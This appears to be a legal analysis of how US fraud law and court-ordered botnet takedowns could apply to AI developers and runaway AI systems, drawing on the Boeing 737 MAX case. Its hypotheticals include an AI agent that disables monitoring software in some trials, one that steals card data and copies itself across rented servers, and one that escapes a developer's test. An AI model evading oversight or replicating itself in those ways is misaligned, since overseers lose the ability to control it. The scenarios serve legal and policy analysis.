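The software, called MCAS, automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines made the nose rise during a sharp high-speed turn that pilots perform only in certification tests. In June 2015 Boeing staff told the FAA that MCAS could activate only in that turn. Boeing later expanded it to work at almost any speed, including the low speeds around take-off and landing.

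One FAA group decided whether the plane was airworthy, and another decided how much training its pilots would need. Boeing told only the first group about the change. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish in a few hours on a tablet. Boeing wanted that decision to stand because simulator training would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines.

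In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) quotes his message to a colleague that day: "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither man corrected the FAA. According to the department's charge, a Boeing employee emailed the training group in January 2017 asking it to "Delete MCAS" from its report because it operated "way outside the normal operating envelope". The final report left MCAS out, and so did the manuals that US airlines gave their pilots.

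The word "unknowingly" matters because an employee who passes on outdated information by mistake has not committed fraud. On the facts Boeing admitted, the conspiracy began when the two pilots learned that the FAA was relying on a false description and decided not to correct it.

### Why prosecutors charged deception

The charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States, under 18 U.S.C. § 371. Prosecutors must show that at least two people agreed to obstruct a lawful function of the government by dishonest means, and that one of them did something to carry out the plan. They don't have to show that anyone died or lost money.

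A homicide charge would have been much harder. The federal manslaughter laws did not cover the deaths on two foreign airliners that crashed abroad, and no federal statute makes it a crime to design an aircraft carelessly. Boeing had also told one part of the FAA the truth about MCAS, which would have helped it argue that it had not hidden a danger from everyone.

The deception was easier to prove because the FAA had to make a specific decision about pilot training. Its training group needed to know when MCAS could activate, a named team at Boeing was responsible for telling the group, and the team's messages showed when its members found out. If the FAA had never reviewed pilot training, the two Boeing pilots could have concealed the same information without obstructing any government function.

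### Two agreements and no trial of the company

The department filed the charge on 7 January 2021 together with a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted the facts and promised not to dispute them if the case went to trial. In return, the department suspended the prosecution for three years, but it reserved the sole right to decide whether Boeing had broken the agreement.

Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, but the criminal penalty was less than a tenth of that. Most of the money compensated airlines for the grounding of their planes, and Boeing could count payments it had already made. The department did not require an independent monitor, partly because it found that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

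The only person prosecuted over the deception was Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot. The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* describes an indictment accusing him of fraud involving aircraft parts and of cheating airlines out of tens of millions of dollars. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing had therefore admitted to a conspiracy through two employees, neither of whom was convicted, much as BP had admitted to manslaughter although no employee was convicted of it.

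Two days before the agreement was due to expire in January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty and serve probation.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor and partly because of the role of the department's diversity policy in that choice. Fortune (2025) reported that the rejection ended up helping Boeing, because the company was free to contest the case again and a new administration took office during the renegotiation. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and the department asked the judge to dismiss the charge.

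| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | Nothing |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | No fixed amount | At least $455 million |
| Outside supervision | None, but Boeing reports to the department | A consultant chosen by Boeing, who also reports to the department |
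| The charge | Suspended | Dismissed, but the department can refile it if Boeing breaks the agreement |

The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) describes the combined penalty of $487.2 million as the legal maximum, which is twice the $243.6 million Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training. But the law also allows a fine of twice the loss. If prosecutors had proved that the deception caused the airlines' $1.77 billion in losses, the maximum would have been $3.54 billion. To do so, they would have had to convince a jury that the planes were grounded because of what Boeing's pilots hid, and not just because MCAS was dangerous.

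O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025. But in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. The department had said it might lose at trial, and pointed to Forkner's acquittal. O'Connor called this claim "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime.

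O'Connor was right that Boeing's confession made the case against it much stronger than the case against Forkner, who had confessed to nothing and faced different charges. His claim that the admitted facts were about Boeing's corporate culture is less convincing. Those facts mainly concern two pilots, and the department had relied on its view that the misconduct was limited when it decided against a monitor in 2021.

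The judge's opinion of the agreement made no legal difference. A judge may refuse a prosecutor's request to dismiss a charge only in extreme cases, for example if the prosecutor took a bribe. Prosecutors must give real reasons, but the judge cannot reject those reasons just because he finds them weak. Jonathan Sack, a defence lawyer, sees the case as evidence that prosecutors have wide discretion which courts can do little to review (Sack 2025, *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close*). If an AI developer reached a similar agreement, the public would depend almost entirely on the department to make its terms adequate.

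### What the families could and could not do

The Crime Victims' Rights Act gives victims of federal crimes the right to confer with prosecutors, to be treated fairly and to be told promptly about any plea bargain or deferred prosecution agreement. It defines a victim as someone "directly and proximately harmed" by a federal offence.

In February 2020 the department told a representative of the families of people killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, which was untrue. The families learned of the 2021 agreement only after it was complete. The department said they weren't legally victims, because Boeing's crime was lying to the FAA.

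O'Connor disagreed in October 2022, holding that relatives had shown that the conspiracy directly and proximately harmed the people who died. To be heard, the families had to prove a causal link to the deaths, which prosecutors had avoided having to do. In a later ruling, O'Connor found that the department had violated the families' right to confer, but through a legal error and not in bad faith. He concluded that he had no power to change the agreement.

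The families then opposed the 2025 dismissal, although some relatives supported it. They lost on 31 March 2026 in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. The court held that their complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, and that a video call in May 2025 had satisfied their right to confer about the new agreement. It also held that the Act gave it no power to review whether dismissing the charge was in the public interest.

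The families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the first part of the ruling gave companies a loophole (Chiem (2026), in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Their argument had merit, because the department made a deal in violation of their rights, and Boeing's failure to keep the deal then prevented them from challenging it. The court refused to rehear the case in May (Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

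Payments from the new victims' fund were about to begin in September, according to Ryan's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026). Divided equally among 346 estates, the fund provides about $1.28 million for each. Families could also sue Boeing themselves. In August 2026, an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

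Whether victims of an AI failure would have these rights depends on whom the developer deceived. Suppose a developer lies to a hospital about safety tests, the hospital installs the system because of the lie, and patients die. Their families would have a good claim to be crime victims. If the developer told the same lie only to its investors, the families would probably have no rights under the Act, because the lie would not have led to the deaths.

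### Whom an AI developer might deceive

Congress has not required developers to get federal approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so no agency makes a decision about each model as the FAA did about pilot training. Prosecutors would usually have to find someone else who relied on a developer's lie about safety. Six laws cover most such cases.

| Law | Who is deceived | What the government must prove | Mental state | Maximum |
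|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 371 | A federal agency | An agreement to obstruct its work dishonestly, and a step to carry it out | Intent | 5 years |
| False statements, § 1001 | The federal government | A material falsehood in a federal matter, or concealment of a material fact that the person had a duty to disclose | Knowing and willful | Usually 5 years |
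| Obstruction, § 1519 | Federal investigators or officials | Destroying, hiding or falsifying a record | Knowing, with intent to obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years |
| Wire fraud, § 1343 | Customers or investors | A scheme to obtain money or property through material falsehoods, using electronic communications | Intent to defraud | Usually 20 years |
| Securities fraud, Securities Exchange Act | Investors | A material falsehood or misleading half-truth connected with buying or selling securities | Willful | 20 years |
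| False Claims Act (civil) | Federal buyers | A false claim for payment, or a false record supporting one, that is material | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness | Triple damages, plus a penalty for each claim |

A falsehood is "material" if it matters enough to the decision at hand. The exact test varies between statutes.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its AI agent tries to switch off monitoring software in 8% of trials. A salesperson who knows this tells a hospital that the agent never does this, and the hospital pays $10 million for it. Prosecutors would naturally charge wire fraud, but two recent Supreme Court decisions affect how they would have to present the case.

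In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the wire fraud conviction of a building contractor who had helped rig the bidding for development work in Buffalo, including a $750 million project. Prosecutors had argued that he deprived the organisation in charge of information it needed to decide how to spend its money. The Court held that the wire fraud statute protects only money and property, which do not include a right to useful information.

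*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) concerned a painting contractor in Philadelphia that won public work by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but used that business only to pass on invoices. The state got satisfactory paintwork and lost no money overall. The Supreme Court still upheld the convictions, holding that a person who uses a material lie to get someone to pay commits fraud even if he provides something of equal value in return.

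Prosecutors therefore wouldn't need to show that the agent ever did harm. They would have to allege that the developer lied to get the $10 million, not merely that it kept the hospital from making an informed choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) suggests that this framing may sometimes decide whether a conviction survives.

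The Court left open how important the lie must be. It might be enough that a reasonable buyer would care about the lie, or it might have to go to the essence of the bargain. A false claim about monitoring would probably meet either test if the hospital had asked for an agent that it could supervise safely. If the hospital bought the agent to sort catering invoices and never asked about monitoring, the developer would have a reasonable defence under the stricter test. Justice Gorsuch worried about such cases and gave the example of a babysitter who lies about her criminal record to get the job and then looks after the children well.

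In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million and had told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping site, with people stepping in only in unusual cases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of workers in a Philippine call centre were entering the orders by hand.

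Nate was a private company, so the case shows that securities fraud isn't limited to firms on the stock market. The case is also unusually simple, because Saniger allegedly claimed a high automation rate while the company's own data showed a rate near zero. Safety is harder to reduce to one number, and a developer can often find a test on which its model did well. Prosecutors would have the best chance if a company had misreported the result of a particular test.

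Federal staff test some models by arrangement with their developers. If a developer gives them a specially trained version and says it is the one on sale, the wire fraud statute would not apply, because the Supreme Court does not treat the government's regulatory interests as property. Prosecutors could instead charge false statements under § 1001, and also conspiracy under § 371 if two employees had planned the deception together.

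A lie can violate § 1001 even if it did not influence an official decision, as long as it could have. That is easier to prove than the causal link the Boeing families needed. Concealment is harder to prosecute because courts have generally required a legal duty to disclose the hidden fact. A developer that volunteers for a test may have no such duty unless its agreement with the testers creates one.

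The False Claims Act, which covers sales to the federal government, has the lowest mental-state requirement of the six. A company acts "knowingly" under the Act if it recklessly disregards whether its claim is true. Suppose an agency pays $50 million for an AI system after the developer certifies that it has passed a required security test. The company official who signed the certification had not checked, despite an email warning him that the system had failed. He may not have committed a crime, but if the system was worth $20 million less than promised, the company could owe $60 million in triple damages, plus a penalty for each invoice.

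Employees can bring these suits on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. That gives engineers who know about a failed test a strong reason to come forward. The main limit is materiality. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence the violation did not matter to it. Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that the Court used *Escobar*'s account of materiality in *Kousisis*.

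Section 1519 covers tampering with evidence, and its maximum sentence is four times as long as the one for a false statement. Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. The law can apply even if no investigation is under way. If an engineer deletes an agent's activity logs after a fatal accident because she expects federal investigators to ask for them, she could be guilty even if no one committed a crime in causing the accident.

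### Facts, promises and opinions

AI developers now publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more capable, and risk reports, which describe test results and the developer's view of the danger. Some file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and some have made commitments to the White House, including in the White House Accord. Prosecutors could treat any of these documents as evidence of fraud, but only if it contains a falsehood that helped deceive one of the audiences above.

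Statements of fact are the easiest for prosecutors to use. For example, "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release" is false if nobody ran the test. "We review every model before release" in a company's safety framework is also a statement of fact, although it reads like a policy.

A company that sincerely promises not to release a model that fails a particular test, but later releases one under commercial pressure, has not committed fraud. To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise.

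The best illustration is a case against the mortgage lender Countrywide, which had contracts to sell good-quality home loans to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government proved that Countrywide knowingly sold them bad loans, and a judge imposed a penalty of $1.27 billion. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York threw out the penalty because the government had shown that Countrywide deliberately broke its contracts, but not that it had intended to do so when it signed them.

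A developer's commitments to the White House would raise the same problem. Prosecutors could use § 1001 if an email from the week of signing read "we'll sign, but we're never going to do this". Without such evidence, a broken commitment would be politically embarrassing but wouldn't support a § 1001 case. A later letter to officials falsely claiming that the company had kept the commitment would be much more useful to prosecutors, because it would be a statement of fact.

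Opinions are harder still, because a statement such as "We believe the risk of catastrophic harm is low" can be wrong without being a lie. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents filed for a share sale, the Supreme Court explained that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. The Court's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without disclosing that it hasn't consulted a lawyer.

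A developer that calls the risk low would therefore risk liability if it had run no relevant tests, or if its own safety team had concluded that the risk was high and it omitted this. An honest disagreement within the team would be a weak basis for a case, because the Court expected reasonable investors to understand that an opinion may rest on conflicting evidence. Vague claims such as "safety is at the heart of everything we do" would also do little to support a case, because courts usually treat them as too general to rely on.

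A true statement can also become false later, as the one about MCAS did. Suppose a developer tells federal testers in March that its model cannot write working attack software, but after retraining in May, the model can. If staff know the testers are still relying on the March statement and send them a summary that leaves out the change, the staff are in much the same position as Boeing's pilots.

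### Does fraud law punish candour?

A serious objection to relying on these laws is that cautious lawyers may well advise companies to say less about safety. A developer that publishes a 200-page risk report gives prosecutors and shareholders hundreds of statements to check, but it makes no false statements if it publishes nothing. Saying less would leave outsiders less informed and might make the system more dangerous.

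An honest company faces less risk than the objection implies, at least in criminal law, because an error is not a crime unless someone knew the statement was false or meant to deceive. A report that admits bad results also makes it harder for readers to claim later that the company misled them. But civil suits are expensive even when the company wins, and recklessness may be enough for liability in a shareholder suit, so companies still have a reason to stay quiet.

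Defenders of fraud law reply that many companies aren't free to stay quiet. A company listed on a US stock exchange must describe the significant risks to its business in annual and quarterly reports. A company going public must also describe them in its registration statement, and investors can sue over a material omission there without proving intent.

A listed company also cannot describe a problem as only a possibility once it has happened. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Google did not disclose the flaw, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer would face a similar claim if it warned that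 its agents "could" break into other companies' computers when it knew they already had.

Even so, complete silence is fairly safe under the main anti-fraud rule. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission, even if other rules required the company to disclose the fact. They need a half-truth, which the Court compared to a child telling his parents he had dessert when he ate a whole cake. A pure omission is like not telling them about the cake at all. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out required information.

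The reply is also limited because these duties are meant to protect investors. A company must disclose a danger if it matters to the value of its shares, but a defect that could kill several hundred people might not be financially significant to a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue. Privately held developers do not normally have to file these reports.

On balance, the objection applies to voluntary publications but not when someone with authority asks a question. Boeing could not have avoided the FAA's review by keeping quiet, because US airlines couldn't fly the MAX without it. Both of the department's agreements with Boeing likewise required senior executives to certify that the company had reported any evidence of fraud, and made a false certification punishable under § 1001.

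Federal buyers can already do something similar by writing safety questions into their contracts. A developer that wants the contract has to answer, and a false answer could violate both § 1001 and the False Claims Act. For models the government does not buy, Congress would have to require the answers, as some pending bills would.

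## Shutting down running software by court order: the botnet cases

The Justice Department would need a court order to stop an AI system that is still causing harm, because a prosecution would not stop it. Most of the department's experience shutting down running software comes from botnets. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller, who may use them to steal passwords, send spam or hide the source of an attack. Since 2011, judges have repeatedly let the department disable botnets, sometimes within a day of its request.

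### Coreflood

Coreflood was a program that recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. It had operated for nearly a decade and infected more than two million computers, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. Infected machines regularly contacted a command server for instructions. A machine that got no reply went on collecting passwords, so the FBI had to reply in the criminals' place rather than just switch off the servers.

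1. On 11 April 2011 the department filed a civil complaint in Connecticut against 13 "John Does", whose real names it did not know. It accused them of wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications.
2. The next day the court issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can grant without hearing the other side. The government also seized five command servers and 29 domain names, using separate warrants.
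3. The companies that manage domain names redirected Coreflood's traffic to substitute servers run by the FBI. When an infected computer in the United States asked for instructions, a substitute server told Coreflood to stop running.
4. Coreflood started again whenever someone restarted the computer, so the FBI had to keep repeating the command. Meanwhile it worked with internet providers to warn the owners, who could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood.
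5. The court later extended the order with a preliminary injunction. The FBI also began removing Coreflood from the computers of owners who agreed in writing, and eventually did so on 19,000 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*.

Between 13 and 22 April, the daily number of signals from infected computers fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The memorandum notes that signals are an imperfect measure of how many computers are infected, since a computer that restarts several times a day sends several.

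The order covered only machines in the United States, so foreign computers never received the stop command. Most of the fall in Coreflood's activity probably happened because the program could no longer download new versions of itself, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up with it.

Even so, the stop command protected people in the meantime. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Its staff could concentrate on repairs because the program was no longer sending out data.

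### Deleting software from other people's machines

In the KV botnet case, the FBI deleted malicious software from home and small-office routers without asking the owners first. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had taken over hundreds of these routers in the United States and were using them to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure. Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models too old to receive security updates.

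A magistrate judge in Texas approved the operation on 6 December 2023, after an FBI agent swore to the facts by telephone. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* explains that agents would use the botnet's own commands to find infected routers, delete the software and make reinfection harder. They had already tested the deletion command on every Cisco and NetGear model they had found in the network.

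The department announced the operation in January 2024. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, restarting a router undid the operation's protection and left the router open to reinfection.

A similar operation removed PlugX, a program that another group of Chinese state-backed hackers used to steal information. French police had taken control of the server that sent PlugX its commands, and the FBI worked with them to make the program delete itself. The Justice Department obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the department had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

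The Justice Department still uses these methods. Its *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes an operation, announced on 12 November, in which the department removed malicious software from more than 100 servers and seized domain names. Criminals had used Gootloader in ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims, who lost about $28.8 million.

### What a judge must be shown

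The department has relied mainly on four legal tools.

| Tool | What the department must show | What it can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction against fraud, 18 U.S.C. § 1345 | Someone is committing a listed fraud offence or is about to | An order to stop, or other action to prevent "continuing and substantial injury" | Hacking is not on the list |
| Injunction against interception, § 2521 | Someone is committing felony wiretapping or is about to | The same | Covers only the interception of communications |
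| Remote-search warrant, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure | Probable cause, in an investigation of computer damage under the CFAA, with damaged computers in at least five federal court districts | One warrant to search all of them and seize or copy data | Agents usually have 14 days to carry it out |
| Forfeiture | A link between the property and certain crimes | Domain names, servers and other property | Criminal forfeiture requires a conviction, although a court can authorise seizure earlier |

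The operators of the Coreflood botnet were both stealing money and intercepting messages, so the department could use injunctions against both fraud and illegal interception. It used remote-search warrants against the KV botnet and PlugX malware. Since 2016, a single judge has been able to issue such a warrant for hacked computers in five or more federal districts. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that before then, the department might have needed separate warrants in all 94 districts to deal with a large botnet.

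Courts disagree about whether an injunction under § 1345 or § 2521 requires proof that a violation is more likely than not or only probable cause, according to the Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum of Law* (2017). For a warrant, probable cause means a fair probability, which can be less than an even chance. Both standards are far below proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The department argues that it need not prove irreparable harm, though someone seeking an injunction normally must.

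Judges can act within a day. The department asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska for an order against the Kelihos botnet on 4 April 2017, and the court filed one the next day (*United States v. Levashov*, 2017). In March 2020, a U.S. District Court (2020) acted just as quickly, on a Sunday, against a website offering fake coronavirus vaccine kits.

The preparation takes much longer. Courthouse News reported that Sekoia, a French security company, discovered the PlugX server in September 2023 and that French police had control of it by July 2024. The first US warrant came about eleven months after the discovery. Investigators facing an unfamiliar AI agent would also have to work out how to stop it safely, perhaps within hours.

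The department has long considered the injunction power too narrow. Leslie Caldwell, who then led its Criminal Division, wrote in *Assuring Authority for Courts to Shut Down Botnets* (2015) that courts might be unable to issue an injunction against a botnet used only for hacking. She asked Congress to extend the power to attacks on 100 or more computers. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service still described that change as an option for Congress.

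Private companies have more freedom here than the department does. Microsoft has won injunctions against botnets under the CFAA and under trademark and copyright law. *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021) objects to giving the department similar powers, arguing that judges hear only one side and lack the technical knowledge to check its claims. In 2014, an order Microsoft obtained against a botnet of 18,000 machines cut off nearly five million legitimate web addresses.

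Lubin and Marinotti also doubt that a rule about searching, seizing and copying data permits the FBI to clean up thousands of private computers. In the KV case, the FBI argued that deleting the software amounts to seizing a tool of crime, even if the tool belongs to an innocent person. Judges have accepted similar requests, but usually with no one present to oppose them. Secrecy makes sense against hackers, who could move their servers if warned, but it would be much harder to justify against an AI developer with a known address and a legal department.

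### An agent that copies itself across rented servers

Suppose a criminal releases an AI agent that steals credit card numbers, uses them to rent servers from six cloud companies and installs a copy of itself on each. This is the AI case most like a botnet. The criminal is committing wire fraud, so a judge could use § 1345 to order the companies to shut the servers down. Most of the companies would probably do so voluntarily once they knew what the servers were running.

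The remote-search rule would fit less well because it covers computers that someone has "damaged without authorization". The rented servers are working normally, and the agent is in effect a customer. The department could still get ordinary warrants for servers in particular districts.

Stopping the agent could be harder than getting the order. Coreflood, KV and PlugX all accepted commands from whoever controlled the right server or knew the right protocol, so the FBI could use the software's own controls to stop it. An agent that runs its own copy of a model may have no such controls, in which case investigators would have to find every copy of the agent and switch it off. If every copy depended on a model hosted by a developer, the developer could stop them all by closing one account.

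A botnet can be vulnerable even without a central server. Machines in the Kelihos botnet passed one another instructions and lists of other infected machines. The FBI planned to join these exchanges and supply the address of its own server until the infected machines communicated only with that server. Microsoft had obtained a court order against an earlier version of Kelihos in 2011, but the botnet had come back.

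The agent might also keep moving between servers, as human operators already do. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that the hackers behind a botnet of more than 200,000 devices tried to prevent the FBI from taking it down. An order against the agent would therefore have to cover servers that nobody had identified yet. There is a precedent in a 2020 case about the Trickbot botnet, where a court let Microsoft send hosting companies new addresses as the hackers moved. Servers abroad would be a bigger obstacle, because the department would normally need help from foreign police, as it did in Estonia during the Coreflood operation.

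Suppose the agent escaped from a developer's test by accident. Sections 1345 and 2521 apply only if a person is breaking the law or about to, and fraud requires intent. A warrant requires probable cause to believe a crime has occurred. That might be easy to show at first, since an escaped agent can look like a criminal attack. The case for a warrant would weaken once the developer explained that the escape was an accident, even though the agent would be just as dangerous.

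This gap may matter less than it seems, because the developer would normally want to stop the agent too, and owners of infected computers can consent to its removal. It would matter if someone refused to cooperate, although a warrant would be easier to justify if the developer knowingly left its agent running.

### A model on its developer's own servers

A model that runs only on its developer's servers is the easiest to switch off, because a judge could order the developer to stop offering it and punish the developer for contempt if it disobeyed. The department would not have to find hidden copies or write a deletion command.

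The department would have difficulty finding a law that justifies the order, because offering a dangerous model is not in itself a federal offence. Its best chance is a case where the developer is also lying, because the U.S. Code's *Injunctions against fraud* covers wire fraud, conspiracy to defraud the United States and false statements to the government. If a developer were selling its agent to hospitals by lying about its safety tests, the department could ask a court to stop the fraud.

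But a court would naturally deal with the lie first. The developer could correct its sales material, tell existing customers the truth and go on selling the agent. The department could ask for a complete shutdown as "other action" needed to prevent injury, and its case would be strongest if hospitals could not remove the agent quickly themselves. The developer would reply that customers who now knew the facts could decide for themselves whether to keep using it. The Coreflood defendants never appeared in court, but a large developer would contest the order immediately and bring evidence from customers who relied on the model.

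The department could sometimes supply the missing knowledge by sending a warning. Suppose hospital managers had not noticed that their AI billing agent was producing false bills. If the department showed them the bills and they left the agent running, both an injunction and a prosecution would become much easier.

AI medical devices are an exception because federal food and drug law lets the department ask a court to halt sales of an adulterated device or seize it, without proving that anyone lied.

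### A model that thousands of people have downloaded

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download them and run the model. Once thousands of people have copies, no court order could reliably shut the model down.

People running a downloaded model chose to install it, unlike the victims of a botnet infection. Having the file is normally legal, so the department would have no grounds for a warrant covering all their computers. The model need not contact any server, so there may be no traffic to redirect, and it can run on a machine with no internet connection. The Coreflood order could safely let owners opt out because hardly anyone wants password-stealing software, but nearly everyone who had downloaded a useful model would opt out.

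A court order could limit new downloads. If a site were distributing a model as part of a fraud, a judge could order it to remove the file, and the department might be able to seize the domain. In August, the Justice Department (2026) seized the domains of two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, that Chinese state-backed hackers had used against critical infrastructure. This cut off access because users had to reach the platforms online, but anyone with a copy of a model could upload it somewhere else. A publisher who had committed no fraud would also have a strong free-speech defence.

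The department could still pursue individual users, but only one at a time. If a user was running the model to commit a crime, agents could get a warrant for that person's computer, as they could if the person had used any other tool.

### The power to stop a public nuisance

Under an older power, the department might not need to find a statute or prove anyone's intent. In 1894 railway workers across the country refused to handle trains with Pullman sleeping cars, to support strikers at the Pullman company. Government lawyers obtained an injunction ordering Eugene Debs and other union leaders to stop obstructing the railways and the mail. The leaders ignored it and went to jail for contempt.

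The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentences in *In re Debs* (1895). It reasoned that the Constitution puts the federal government in charge of interstate commerce and the mail, so the government may ask the courts to remove an obstruction to them. The Court compared this to the long-standing power to stop a public nuisance, meaning something, such as a blocked highway, that interferes with a right belonging to the whole public. It did not rely on any statute authorising the suit.

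The department might therefore be able to use *Debs* against an agent that escaped by accident. If the agent was disabling train signals in ten states, the department could argue that it was obstructing interstate commerce as the strike had, whatever its developer intended. The argument would be much weaker against a model that was merely capable of helping someone build a weapon, because the model would not yet be obstructing anything.

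Later courts have been wary of *Debs*. In 1980 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to let the department sue that city over police brutality without authority from Congress. The department tried again in 2021, when it sued Texas over a law that banned most abortions after about six weeks and left enforcement to private lawsuits. A trial judge relied on *Debs* to block the law in October, but an appeals court suspended his order two days later. The Supreme Court heard the case and dismissed it in December without deciding whether the department could sue.

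An AI statute could weaken the power further. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that states could not use federal nuisance law to limit power plants' greenhouse gas emissions, because Congress had already given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. If Congress passed an AI safety law without a shutdown power, developers could argue that it had replaced federal nuisance law in the same way.

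Emergency powers over communications networks, foreign-linked transactions and industrial production belong to the President rather than the department.

### Two attempts to halt development

Florida has asked a court to go further than any botnet order by restricting the development of new AI models. On 28 September 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction that would prevent OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan (2026), *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier argued that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The request followed a lawsuit over the summer that alleged a connection between ChatGPT and a mass shooting (Bonifacic (2026), *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).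 No judge had ruled on the request when these reports appeared.

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

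The nonprofits rely mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop business conduct that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Unfair" is much broader than anything in § 1345, and the plaintiffs do not have to prove a crime. However, private plaintiffs must show they have lost money or property, which may be difficult when the main harm they fear is a future catastrophe. Florida is suing as a state, and its request is also narrower, covering one company and lasting only until there are more safeguards. Both the nonprofits and Florida would still have to convince a judge that developing a model can be unlawful before anyone has used it.

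The department has no equivalent statute. The closest federal law, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, but the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The department's powers to seek injunctions mostly come from statutes on particular subjects, such as fraud, wiretapping, drugs and pollution.

Congress has given the government a broader emergency power over air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, the government can ask a court to immediately restrain a source of pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health. It does not have to show that the polluter intended harm or even broke an emissions limit. The department has no comparable power for AI, although some bills before Congress would create a shutdown power.

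## How the department says it will use its powers: the December 2026 guidance

Since 2024 the department has held that existing criminal law applies to AI. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in a speech at Oxford in February 2024 that price fixing with AI is still price fixing, and identity theft with AI is still identity theft. She also said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI made an offence significantly more dangerous, and compared this to the longer sentences for crimes committed with guns.

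A month later Monaco told the Criminal Division to add AI to its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which prosecutors use to judge how seriously a company tries to prevent crime. In September 2024 the division added questions such as how a company checks that its AI works as intended and how much human judgement it applies to the results.

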